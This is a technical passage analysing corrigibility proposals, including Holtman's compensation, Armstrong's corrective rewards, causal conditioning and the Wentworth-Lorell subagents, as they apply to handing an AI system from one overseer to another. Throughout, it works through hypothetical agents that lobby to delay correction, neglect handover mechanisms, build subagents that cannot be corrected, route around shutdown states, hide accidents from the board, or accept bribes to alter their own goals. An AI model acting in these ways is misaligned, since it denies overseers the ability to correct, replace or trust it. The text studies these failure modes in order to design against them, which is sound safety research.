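B also inherits everything the agent set up under A. Suppose the agent has created 20 automated jobs that order supplies, pay invoices and so on. It could have each job check who holds authority before acting, but this would lose the agent 0.05 points per job, or 1 point in all. Without the check, the jobs follow A's instructions indefinitely. This is the maintenance example again with ε = 1, so the compensated agent leaves out the checks. B inherits more of these jobs the longer A stays in charge.

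The same applies if the agent helps to build its own replacement. If a successor that recognises only A is slightly easier to train than one that recognises whoever holds office, the agent trains the easier one. *Human Control* makes this point about shutdown, noting that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may therefore build subagents that can't be corrected. The paper's guarantee for utility indifference assumes that the agent will be able to obey later, whatever it did earlier.

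After the handover, the agent serves B and would try to stop a job that works against B's goals. But it may no longer be able to, and B's goals may not cover the job. In Holtman's simulated car factory, for example, the agent loses points for building petrol cars after a button press, but it loses none for a subagent that builds only petrol engines, because the rule counts finished cars. Similarly, if nobody told B that the company collects data on its rivals, B's goals might not mention it, and the agent would have no reason to stop the collection.

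Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can stop, because they can't be sure which tasks they will want done later. This is plausible for an agent that faces uncertainty about its work. However, the agent's control over its subagents helps B only while B controls the agent, and it may disappear if B replaces the agent with a different system. Holtman also suggests arranging the market so that components with a built-in stop function are always cheaper. For handovers, a company could supply a standard job template that already includes the authority check, so that leaving the check out would be more expensive.

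*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) handles subagents differently, by letting the agent refuse updates to its subagents as well as to itself. One version penalizes the agent for creating subagents that lack the property, although the analysis assumes a known list of the actions that would create them.

### An agent that avoids its button

An agent doesn't have to damage a mechanism that it can avoid. Carey shows this with a game between a human and an AI system whose reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. In half of all games, the action that the faulty system prefers loses the human 50 points. This combination occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the human's average by 2.5 points, which is more than the human can make up, because no game gives more than 2 points.

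Carey then makes the system obey any shutdown instruction automatically. The human can now order a safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This strategy earns the human 1 point when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the human can give the shutdown instruction only in the game's button state. Once Carey adds a route around that state, the faulty system takes it, and the human's average is negative again.

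As described earlier, utility indifference helps only if the detour leaves the system worse off. Carey notes that the detour could also represent the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. On that reading, the game shows that this kind of indifference fails to preserve shutdown behaviour in subagents. Carey calls this version of indifference naive, so the game alone is weak evidence against the 2015 formula. However, Theorem 6 directly proves a similar failure for that formula.

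In a handover, the button state might be the login page where B first identifies herself. An AI that obeys B perfectly once she logs in could still let the page go offline.

### Holtman's reply

Holtman gives the main published answer. He argues that part of the negative result comes from the model Soares and colleagues used, in which the utility function sits outside the world. Nothing can alter it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else might change it. His agent rates possible futures by its current function but predicts that its future self will act on whatever function it has then.

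The car factory agent has one goal before the button press, which rewards petrol cars, and another after it, which penalises them. At the press, it receives the correction described earlier as a single payment:

f_c = V(first goal) − V(second goal)

Each V is the total discounted reward that an agent pursuing only that goal could expect from that moment on. The two terms play the same roles as the bonus and the penalty in the 2015 formula.

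Holtman shows the agent's actions step by step as a row of symbols. A "p" stands for making ten petrol cars, "e" for making ten electric cars, ">" for making nine petrol cars and lobbying for a later button press, and "#" for the button press itself. Lobbying power is the number of steps by which one round of lobbying delays the press.

| Lobbying power | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
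| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeee…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 1 | `ppppp>>>>…p#` | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 5 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>…` | `pppppp#eeee…` |

Without the compensation, the weakest lobbyist in the table gains one extra step of petrol production, and the strongest lobbies every fifth step and delays the press until the run ends. With the compensation, the press always comes after the sixth step.

### What the payment protects

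Holtman also let the agent rewrite its own goals at the third step. It was indifferent to changes that would not affect its behaviour, such as raising the value of an electric car before the press from 1 to 1.5, still less than the 2 points a petrol car earns. It refused to raise the value to 2 or more. It also refused changes to its second goal that would have made petrol cars at least as attractive as electric ones after the press.

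Under Holtman's formula, an agent indifferent to the press still protects the goal it will have afterwards, because the compensation subtracts what a faithful agent would score under the second goal, regardless of what this agent will score. In the board example, suppose the agent could corrupt its copy of U_B so that it would score only 20 by B's real goals, instead of 60. A faithful agent in its place would still score 60, so Holtman's compensation stays at 40. If B took over, the corrupted agent would end up with 60, instead of the 100 it would have got by leaving U_B alone. Under the 2015 formula, the compensation would rise to 80 and the agent would lose nothing.

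This protection weakens as B's chance of getting the job falls. If B has a 1 per cent chance, the agent expects to lose only 0.4 points by corrupting U_B, so it would do so for any gain above 0.4 points.

Broken handover software is different because it would reduce even a faithful agent's score to 0. Holtman's compensation, like the 2015 version, then rises to 100, so the agent neglects the software. The compensation therefore protects the agent's goals but not the equipment it needs to pursue them after the change.

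Holtman's simulation shows this. He added a process that would disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent stopped it at step 3, which meant building one fewer car. The agent with the compensation did not stop it. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for three, and then stood idle. An agent with neither the compensation nor any other correction did stop the process, although it also lobbied for a later press. Leaving the process running saved 2 points before the press and lost 10 points in each step from step 10, a smaller version of the trade-off in the maintenance example.

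Much therefore depends on which parts of a handover mechanism belong to the agent's goals. In one of Holtman's designs, a remote centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue with its first goal, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. The code that checks the messages is part of the agent's core, so the agent has an incentive to protect it. If the centre breaks down, the messages stop and the agent changes goal. A board could do the same by having A's authority lapse unless the board keeps renewing it. The agent would not need to look after the renewal system, but B would still need a working way to give instructions after A's authority had lapsed.

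### Protecting the equipment

Holtman adds a second term, g_c, to protect the equipment. Before the press, the agent loses 10,000 points in any step where an agent pursuing the second goal could expect to earn less than 5 points from then on. With this term, the agent gave up one car at step 3 to stop the harmful process and went on building electric cars after the press. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that Holtman uses to calculate V(first goal), so it does not depend on when the press comes, and it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

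Theorem 6 still holds, but its condition is no longer met. In the board example, the designer could set a floor of 30 for the score under B. The agent would then lose 10,000 points for neglect under A as well, so neglect would no longer be the better action under A. In exchange, the agent obeys A's goals less fully, which Holtman allows as an exception to the fifth requirement.

The floor guarantees only a minimum. If doing only part of the maintenance scored 99.5 under A and 31 under B, the agent would prefer it to full maintenance, which scores 99 and 59. A higher floor would help, but if B's prospects later fell below it for an unrelated reason, the agent might sacrifice nearly all of A's work to restore them. The floor also covers only B's goals, not B's control. If the agent could score 40 by B's goals without hearing from B, it could let the software fail and still be above the floor.

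Holtman tested subagents by letting the agent build a second petrol line, run by a subagent that either obeyed stop signals or ignored them. Both options cost the same. With the compensation alone, the agent was indifferent between them. With g_c added, it chose the subagent that obeyed, because a line that ignored the stop signal would lose 20 points per step after the stop button was pressed, while the electric line earned only 10.

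The agent that received 90 per cent of the payment and lobbied a little also built the stoppable line, even without g_c. In the board example, 90 per cent compensation also works at even odds. Maintenance is worth 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × (59 + 36) = 97 and neglect is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0 + 90) = 95, so the agent maintains the software. But if B's chance falls below 1 in 6, the agent goes back to neglect.

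### The assumptions behind the proof

Holtman proves that his agent pursues the first goal before the press and the second goal after it, given three assumptions:

- The agent always has a best action that keeps its reward function intact, and nothing else in the world alters that function.
- A reward function gives the same score whichever reward function the agent is carrying.
- The rest of the world behaves the same whichever function the agent is carrying.

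For the other requirements, he relies partly on design measures and on incentives he expects to arise, as when he argues that the agent won't build unstoppable subagents for smaller tasks, such as making engines.

The first assumption is the most doubtful in a contested handover. Holtman tested it with a cat that offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes its compensation term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied for a later press. When he added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty could make the agent build elaborate defences against remote dangers such as meteorites. It would also let anyone extort resources by threatening to change the function.

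An outgoing overseer, A, is well placed to do what the cat does. A could offer the agent a larger budget for its current work in return for deleting the compensation term, or have an engineer delete it. Holtman's proof doesn't cover an agent in that position, and he lists the agent's behaviour after a successful attack as an open problem.

Dropping the third assumption leads to what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a device that disrupts electric production if it detects an agent with only the second goal. The real agent has the combined function, so the device never affects it. But the compensation subtracts the imagined earnings of an agent with only the second goal, and the device lowers those earnings, so the compensation goes up. In the simulation, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to receive the compensation sooner. In a company, the agent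 might persuade suppliers to boycott any AI built solely to serve B. Holtman later changed the compensation so that the proof needs only a version of the first assumption, which removes the incentive for self-sabotage but not the problem of bribery.

### Valuing the mechanism directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a newer proposal, drops indifference and makes access to the off-switch a goal in itself. It gives the agent five utilities, in order of priority: deference, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and its ordinary task. The designer weights them so that gains on the task can't outweigh violations of the safety terms. If the second utility protected the handover software instead of the off-switch, the point the agent saves by neglecting that software would no longer outweigh the utility it would lose.

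The proposal would need some changes for this purpose. The switch term penalises any change, up or down, in the probability that the switch works, so taken literally it would discourage the agent from repairing a switch that was already broken. In the single-step model, the world also stays as it is when the agent does nothing, whereas handover software stops working if nobody renews its keys.

Subagents would inherit all five utilities, which is more than indifference provides, but it is hard to check that the subagents still have these utilities after someone has tampered with the system. The paper proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so B could test the inherited subagents over her first month, but a job that A had set to run at the end of the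 year would pass that test.

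## Distorted bets when overseers are replaced after failures

Boards often replace an overseer because something has gone wrong. Compensation is meant to cancel what the agent loses from the replacement, but it can also cancel what the agent loses from the failure that prompted it. When it does, the agent makes a distorted bet, choosing as if the handover could not happen.

### The coin and the arm

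Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is waiting for the result of a coin toss. Under its normal goal, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent can watch, or build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the 2015 formula, the agent maximises the score it expects in the cases where the button stays unpressed.

- If it watches, half of those cases are heads, so it expects 5.
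- If it builds the arm, all of those cases are heads, so it expects 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the compensation raises the agent's score to 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how welcome the news of having taken it would be. Even if heads came up only once in 1,000 tosses, the arm would raise the agent's expected score from 0.01 to 10.

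This is consistent with the earlier result that a compensated agent gives up nothing to change only the odds of a press, because the arm also changes which cases end in a press. The agent would give up almost 5 points for that change.

In a company, the coin could be a project with an even chance of success, worth 10 by A's goals if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the agent drafts A's new contract and adds a clause under which B takes over if the project fails. This clause raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10 without making the project more likely to succeed. The board might welcome the clause as good governance.

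An agent that can't tamper with the contract could do something more harmful. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its button may commit itself to destructive acts whenever it is disappointed, so that the humans press the button for it. They add that if the humans tend to press the button after what the agent considers very good news, the agent has an incentive to change the humans. A company that promoted A to a different post after every success would create the same incentive.

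### Dismissal after an accident

The agent doesn't have to arrange anything if the board already dismisses overseers after failures. Suppose it has a safe plan that scores 10 and a risky plan that scores 12 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the risky plan causes an accident that scores −1,000, after which the board dismisses A and appoints B.

- The risky plan's true expectation is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −89.2.
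- The compensated agent considers only the cases where A stays. None of them contains an accident, so it values the risky plan at 12.

The agent compares 12 with 10 and takes the risk. If B's goals also value the accident at −1,000, the compensation after an accident is 12 − (−1,000) = 1,012 points, which cancels the loss. Without compensation, the agent would have chosen the safe plan.

The distortion is larger when the board more reliably holds overseers to account by dismissing them after accidents. If A sometimes keeps the job after an accident, some of the cases where A stays include one, and the agent takes those into account. With a loss of 1,000, the agent takes the risk only if the board dismisses A after more than about 98 per cent of accidents. If A's term instead ended on a fixed date, whatever the results, the agent would value the risky plan at −89.2 and avoid it. With an accident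 worth −20, the risky plan has a true expectation of 8.8 and is still the worse choice, but the agent takes it if the board dismisses A after more than 40 per cent of accidents.

A designer might withhold the compensation when a dismissal follows an accident. The agent would then avoid the risky plan, but if an accident happened anyway, A's dismissal would leave the agent worse off, so it would have a reason to hide the accident from the board.

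Making B the reference overseer has the opposite effect. Suppose B has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over for unrelated reasons, and a third plan scores 12 unless the same accident happens, which now has a 1 in 1,000 chance. This plan is worth about 11 on average, more than the safe plan. But accidents make up about a tenth of the cases where B takes over, which lowers the plan's average score in those cases to about −80, so an agent that plans for those cases rejects it.

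### Fixed weights

The mixture that Arbital discusses gives each goal a fixed weight, whatever the chance of the switch. For two overseers with equal weights, the agent would maximise

0.5 × E[U_A | A; a] + 0.5 × E[U_B | B; a]

This leads the agent to maintain the handover software again, even if B has little chance of getting the job, because maintenance is now worth 79 and neglect 50. The agent also gains nothing by changing only the candidates' chances.

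The agent does gain by choosing which events go with which overseer. In Arbital's example, an asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit Earth, and the agent always gives a weight of 0.75 to the cases where its button stays unpressed and 0.25 to the cases where it is pressed. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid therefore misses in all the unpressed cases, and the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

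An agent with two overseers, A and B, could do this with the company's money. Suppose a ticket costs 1 point and pays 1,000 points once in a million draws. The agent buys one and arranges for B to take over unless it wins. Its score is 999 points higher when A stays and 1 point lower when B takes over. With equal weights, the agent counts this as a gain of 499 points. A compensated agent would do the same, but fixed weights at least make the agent count the losses when B takes over.

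They can make it count those losses too heavily. With equal weights, the third plan above comes to roughly −34, although its true value is about 11.

Like the 2015 formula, the mixture is undefined if either overseer has no chance of being appointed. If B has no chance, the designer could drop B's term and give A the full weight, but then the agent would gain by making B's appointment impossible. If A is worth 100 and B 60, the mixture is worth 80 while B has any chance and 100 once B has none. The agent would be indifferent to cutting B's chance from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but would make sacrifices to remove the last 1 per cent.

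Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered letting the weights match the true probabilities while the agent treats them as fixed. In the simple version that Arbital describes, the agent looks for an action that is best given the probability of a press under that action, but there may be no such action. Suppose a project is 99 per cent likely to fail, failure is bad by both overseers' goals, and B starts with a 10 per cent chance.

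1. The agent ties B's appointment to failure, which seems to cut the chance of failure to 10 per cent.
2. But B is now 99 per cent likely to take over. With that probability held fixed, it looks better to tie B's appointment to success, which seems to cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent.
3. That makes B only 1 per cent likely to take over, so tying B's appointment to failure looks best again.

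### Causal conditioning

Olah and Taylor proposed using a causal intervention rather than conditioning. Conditioning on A staying means considering the cases where A stays, along with everything that tends to be true in those cases. A causal intervention, written do(A), means supposing that something outside the normal course of events puts A in the job, while everything that would usually influence the decision stays as it was. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but left the details to later work.

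It does fix the examples so far. If something prevents the button from being pressed regardless of how the coin lands, the coin lands heads half the time with or without the arm, so both options are worth 5. If A keeps the job regardless of accidents, the risky plan has its full 10 per cent chance of an accident and is worth −89.2.

A commenter on the forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* sketches a version with fixed weights, called causal utility mixing. For two overseers it would be

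λ_A × E[U_A | do(A); a] + λ_B × E[U_B | do(B); a]

where the designer chooses the weights λ_A and λ_B. With equal weights, maintenance still scores 79 against 50, the lottery trick no longer works, and the formula can be evaluated even for a candidate with no chance. The commenter notes that no utility function seems to represent such an agent, and leaves open whether it would stay consistent if it could modify itself.

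The drawback is that the agent plans for worlds unlike the real one. Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent of this kind could misbehave because it assigns the actual world a probability at or near zero. Suppose every member of the board votes for B after an accident. Under do(A), the agent plans for a company where the whole board wants A gone but A is still in charge. It might spend money protecting A's projects from a hostile board, although the real company will never have that board with A in charge.

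Bets on the appointment itself also remain distorted. An agent that weights A and B equally accepts a bet that wins 10 points if A gets the job and loses 9 if B does, even when it correctly assigns B a 99 per cent chance of being appointed, which gives the bet an expected value of −8.81 points.

Holtman's compensation term also avoids the accident problem. It covers only utility from the change of overseer onward, so if the agent loses 1,000 points before A is dismissed, the term does not make up for that loss.

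### Two subagents with vetoes

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post by Wentworth and Lorell, builds causal conditioning into an agent made of two subagents. One has the normal goal and plans as if the button will stay unpressed, while the other has the shutdown goal and plans as if the button will be pressed. Both treat that outcome as fixed, whatever anyone does. The agent acts only when both subagents agree, and otherwise takes a default action. For a handover, one subagent would have A's goals and expect A to stay, and the other would have B's goals and expect B to take over.

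Wentworth and Lorell make three claims for this design:

- The subagents bet all their influence on the button. Each agrees to give up control if it turns out to be wrong, because each is certain that it won't be.
- The agent keeps its options open. It won't take an action that either subagent rates below the default, such as building a successor that ignores the shutdown goal.
- The agent doesn't manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks anything can affect it. They are least confident of this claim, since bets with outside parties might create an incentive to interfere.

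The risky plan fails here because A's subagent values it at −89.2. Whether the agent maintains the handover software depends on the default. If the default is maintenance, B's subagent vetoes neglect, which would cut its score from 59 to 0. If the default is neglect, A's subagent can veto maintenance, which would cut its score from 100 to 99.

Wentworth and Lorell say their design creates the problem of choosing a default. If the default is doing nothing, which is the obvious choice, a shutdown subagent may be content with it and veto everything else. This should matter less for handovers because B's goals usually require some work. The design also needs a way to divide bargaining power. A commenter argues that with true vetoes, each subagent could threaten to block everything unless it got an equal share.

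The post leaves several other problems open. The subagents might disagree about what counts as a press, or one might escape the arrangement and act alone. The design also doesn't make the agent protect its human operators or keep the button working, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect. In the comments, one of them adds that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the reading to favour it. Another commenter replies that an agent with so much at stake might want to lock the button in a vault, where nobody could cut its wires. An agent designed this way for handovers would keep a careful record of who had been appointed, but would have no reason to give the board access to it.

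One objection is that a shutdown subagent may veto worthwhile investments. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 in every later period. A subagent that expects to stop after the first period would count only the loss. The reply in the comments is that this depends on how the shutdown goal scores the investment. B's subagent would usually have more reason to agree to an investment such as a new factory, since B could use it too.

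The number of subagents is a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell propose one for every possible sequence of instructions, and a commenter warns that with exponentially many vetoes, at least one will almost certainly block any action. The board of five drawn from 20 candidates would need 15,504 subagents. If each independently vetoed one proposal in 1,000, hardly any proposal would pass.

Another commenter points out that the subagents' false certainty will also lead the agent to bet that the button is independent of the person pressing it, and to lose money to anyone who knows better. The suggested fix is to add a third subagent that trades on accurate probabilities, but it is unclear whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

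### Weak indifference and sane pure bets

*An Impossibility Proof* explains why repairs keep running into bad bets. It takes an event the agent should be indifferent to and a utility function U that the agent should otherwise pursue, and sets two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions give the event the same probability and one has higher expected utility, the agent prefers that one.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility when the event happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that one.

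The second condition rules out accepting a lower score to change the probability of the event. If an agent turned down an action that scored better whether or not the event happened, its only reason could be the action's effect on that probability.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a peacemaker who will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

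| Action | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance, and NS has the higher expected value. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
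2. SS beats NS whichever country wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected value. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN beats SN whichever country wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

These preferences are circular, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions in every situation. The compensated agent violates the condition of sane pure bets. With Northland's victory as its reference case, it picks NN because NN is worth 1.0 if Northland wins, although it is worth only 0.1 on average. The post's example is an agent that values paperclips and bets, in a sealed container, on whether anyone will shut it down. It would accept a bet that creates one extra paperclip if nobody does and destroys a million if somebody does, even though the bet cannot affect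 the shutdown.

The proof covers handovers because it holds for any event and any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. "Northland wins" can therefore be replaced with "A gets the job". The courier could be a task that takes up one candidate's staff and hurts that candidate's chances, and the bet could be equipment that only one candidate would use.

For an agent that adopts its overseer's goals, however, the first condition depends on how many of A's points are worth one of B's, as the weighted average of the two overseers did. Dividing every value in the Southland column by 10 would make NN a better bet than NS and break the circle. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because someone could rebuild the circle with new numbers for any exchange rate the designer picked. But the designer has to choose a rate before anyone can say which bets are sane.

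Commenters on the post criticise both conditions. One argues that the sane pure bets condition demands too much, because two actions can leave the same chance of shutdown for very different reasons. An AI might run careful medical trials that satisfy everyone, or release a virus that makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the virus scored higher, the condition would favour it. Another doesn't want an AI to make contingency plans for its own shutdown. That objection is weaker for handovers, because a company wants its AI to prepare for B.

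Weak indifference looks more doubtful when boards dismiss overseers for failure. A commenter objects that shutdown can be evidence of low utility. Dismissal after an accident is clearly such evidence. Suppose the board dismisses overseer A if there is an accident and keeps A otherwise, and the agent can work in two ways.

| | Score without an accident | Score with an accident | Chance of an accident | Expected score |
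|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | −1,000 | 0.001 | 8.99 |
| Careless | 12 | −998 | 0.1 | −89.0 |

Careless work saves 2 points whether or not A keeps the job, so weak indifference requires the agent to work carelessly. But the agent would choose careful work to prevent accidents, and A's better chance of staying would be a side effect. Weak indifference doesn't distinguish this from working carefully to protect A, so it seems a mistake to require it in full for handovers that follow failures.

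### No preference between overseers

The circle also depends on the agent ranking the options in each pair. Thornley calls the general assumption Completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference ends with even the smallest improvement to one side. Without Completeness, an agent can have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after small improvements. Someone with no preference between two job offers may still have none after one employer adds 50 dollars to the salary.

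Thornley illustrates a drawback of Completeness with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Within each run length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can be neutral in at most six of the 36 comparisons between a short run and a long one. If the two runs were A's tenure and B's, the agent would care who got the job in at least 30 of the 36. With preferential gaps, it could be neutral in all 36.

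*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, another forum post, reaches the same idea by considering an agent's behaviour. If an agent will give something up to improve its results while the button is unpressed, but never to switch between pressed and unpressed outcomes, no complete ranking of outcomes fits its behaviour. The post then warns that such gaps in the agent's preferences tend to close, which it calls trammelling. Suppose the agent prefers a good result under A to a bad one, and has no preference between either of these and B taking over. It can agree in advance to bring B in when A's result would be bad and to keep B out when A's result would be good. If these two changes offset each other, B's overall chance of taking over stays the same, but the results under A improve. In the coin example, a board that would have appointed B at random half the time now appoints B exactly when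 the coin lands tails.

Thornley replies in the comments with a rule called Timestep Dominance. An agent that follows it never chooses an option that does worse than another at every possible shutdown time. He expects resisting shutdown to break this rule because it uses up resources, and he argues that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference it already has. This is a good answer to plain resistance, which gains the agent nothing at any given shutdown time. It is less convincing against the arm, which uses few resources and improves the cases where the button isn't pressed.

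Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, develops the idea by proposing to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. He proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths. The equivalent for handovers, which the paper doesn't propose, would be an agent that has preferences only between outcomes under the same overseer. It would ignore how its plans change each candidate's chances of becoming the overseer.

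In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages them to choose at random between lengths. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the trained agents scored close to the maximum in small grid worlds, both for choosing evenly between lengths and for collecting coins within each length. The same method for overseers would reward an agent for picking its overseer at random. Designers would hope that this agent also wouldn't give up anything to influence a real appointment. But if it could settle the appointment without giving anything up, it might pick an overseer at random instead of leaving the decision to the board.

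*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares these agents to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The paper's criticism is that these agents perform worse. In one example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five, but the trained agent extends it only some of the time. The loss grows without limit as the extra coins become more valuable.

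Ignoring the odds is partly the aim when an agent can influence who oversees it, because nobody wants it to choose the candidate under whom it would score best. But the careless worker reasons like the tax-dodger, so an agent that ignored the odds would also work carelessly. In the war example, such an agent has no preference between NN and NS, so its preferences no longer form a circle. It still prefers NN to SN and SS to NS, since each is better whichever country wins. That leaves NN and SS, each worth 0.1, and rules out SN and NS, each worth 0.8.

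## Compensation across several handovers

Models of shutdown usually end with a single button press, but an AI system can have several overseers in succession. A company's system might pass from A to B this year and from B to C the next. A compensation term fixed in advance can't cover such a sequence, because nobody knows at the start who will follow whom, or how well the agent could do under each overseer at the time of the handover. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) has the agent calculate a new compensation term every time its goal changes.

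### A payment at each change

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this compensation a corrective reward. Like the compensation in Holtman's car factory, it equals the value the agent expected under its old goal minus the value it expects under the new one.

Armstrong writes the change from goal u to goal v as a replacement of the agent's whole utility function. Before the change it is u + k, where k is a constant left over from earlier changes. Afterwards it is

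v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + k

Here u → v means that the change goes through, and u → u means that something blocks it permanently. Armstrong sends the instruction through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that both averages are defined.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 17 covers one change, at a fixed time t, from a reward R to a reward R′:

- Up to t, the agent's policy is optimal for the expected total of R.
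- After t, its policy is optimal for the expected total of R′.

As with the 2015 formula, the compensation can't affect choices the agent makes after receiving it, and beforehand it cancels everything the agent expects to gain from R′.

Their example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one if a human catches it giving a wristband to someone under 18, but humans seldom catch it. Without compensation, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because this is worth 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for judging by how old people look. If it receives compensation when it moves to the bar, it decides who gets a wristband by how old they look.

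Theorem 17 covers only one change. Armstrong had already applied his 2015 rule to a sequence of goals, noting that no change in the sequence alters the agent's expected total. His forum post *Indifference* (2019) sketches a proof for changes at every time step in tasks of fixed length.

To apply this to overseers, suppose the agent works for three years and can score 50 points a year by A's goals, 30 by B's and 45 by C's. B takes over after the first year and C after the second.

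1. When B takes over, two years remain. The agent could have scored 100 under A and can score 60 under B, so it receives 40.
2. When C takes over, one year remains. The agent could have scored 30 under B and can score 45 under C, so it pays back 15.

| Overseers | Year 1 | First payment | Year 2 | Second payment | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 50 | none | 50 | none | 50 | 150 |
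| A, B, B | 50 | 40 | 30 | none | 30 | 150 |
| A, B, C | 50 | 40 | 30 | −15 | 45 | 150 |
| A, B, A | 50 | 40 | 30 | −20 | 50 | 150 |

The agent's total is always what it would have scored by serving A for three years, so it neither gains nor loses from a change in who oversees it next.

For this to work, the designer has to calculate each payment as if the new overseer were permanent, even when everyone knows that B will leave in a year. Suppose the designer instead used a realistic forecast, which accounts for the agent serving C in year 3, when its work might score only 10 by B's goals. The forecast for B would drop from 60 to 40, and the first payment would rise to 60. The agent would end up with 170 if B and then C take over, compared with 150 if A stays, so it would have a reason to lobby for B.

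### Whose goals the agent serves

The agent works fully for A in year 1, for B in year 2 and for C in year 3. But it gives no weight to an overseer's goals before that overseer arrives. Suppose it keeps an archive that A and B never use but C will need. Deleting the archive in year 1 gains 1 point under A and lowers year 3 under C from 45 points to 10.

The agent deletes the archive. It scores 51 in year 1, and the second payment becomes 30 − 10 = 20 instead of −15, which makes up for the low score in C's year and brings the total to 151. If the archive had survived until year 2, the agent would have deleted it then for the same small saving under B, even with C's arrival already scheduled.

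Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a slight gain now. He calls this a feature of the setup, because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

A can lose out too. Armstrong proves that if the agent can raise A's score now or raise it more later, it waits, even when it knows that it will have a different goal by then. Suppose finishing a report this year is worth 10 points to A, and finishing it next year, with better data, is worth 12. The agent puts it off, B takes over, and nobody finishes the report. A company that changed overseers every year could accumulate many unfinished projects this way.

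Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this kind of planning "bureaucratic blindness" and partly defends it. A government agency goes on approving solar-panel grants until the day a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know why the policy is changing. A project team that leaves the risk of cancellation out of its plans never spends its budget on lobbying management to continue the project. This is a fair defence of how the agent does its daily work, but an agency can also assign staff to prepare for the new policy. Holtman concedes that the agent is "too perfectly blind" and adds a more general version of the penalty described earlier.

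### Reactions to an agent that ignores its new overseer

Holtman's agent takes its goal from an input terminal, where authorised people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. The agent receives a corrective reward at each upload. Holtman proves that this agent is indifferent to "who or what controls" the terminal's future signals. Formally, if two worlds differ only in what determines those signals, the agent behaves identically in both. This is probably the closest published result to indifference about an overseer's identity.

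The proof assumes that the signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. It also covers only the signal, not the equipment, so the agent might still dismantle the terminal for spare parts.

Even with this indifference, the agent sometimes lobbies. In one version of Holtman's car factory, people wreck the petrol line if the agent ignores an update and builds unwanted petrol cars for three steps. The real agent never ignores an update, so this never happens. But the agent calculates its compensation by imagining a future in which it keeps building petrol cars after the update, and in that future people do wreck the line. The compensation is therefore less than the utility the agent would have received if the update had never come, so the agent may gain by delaying the update.

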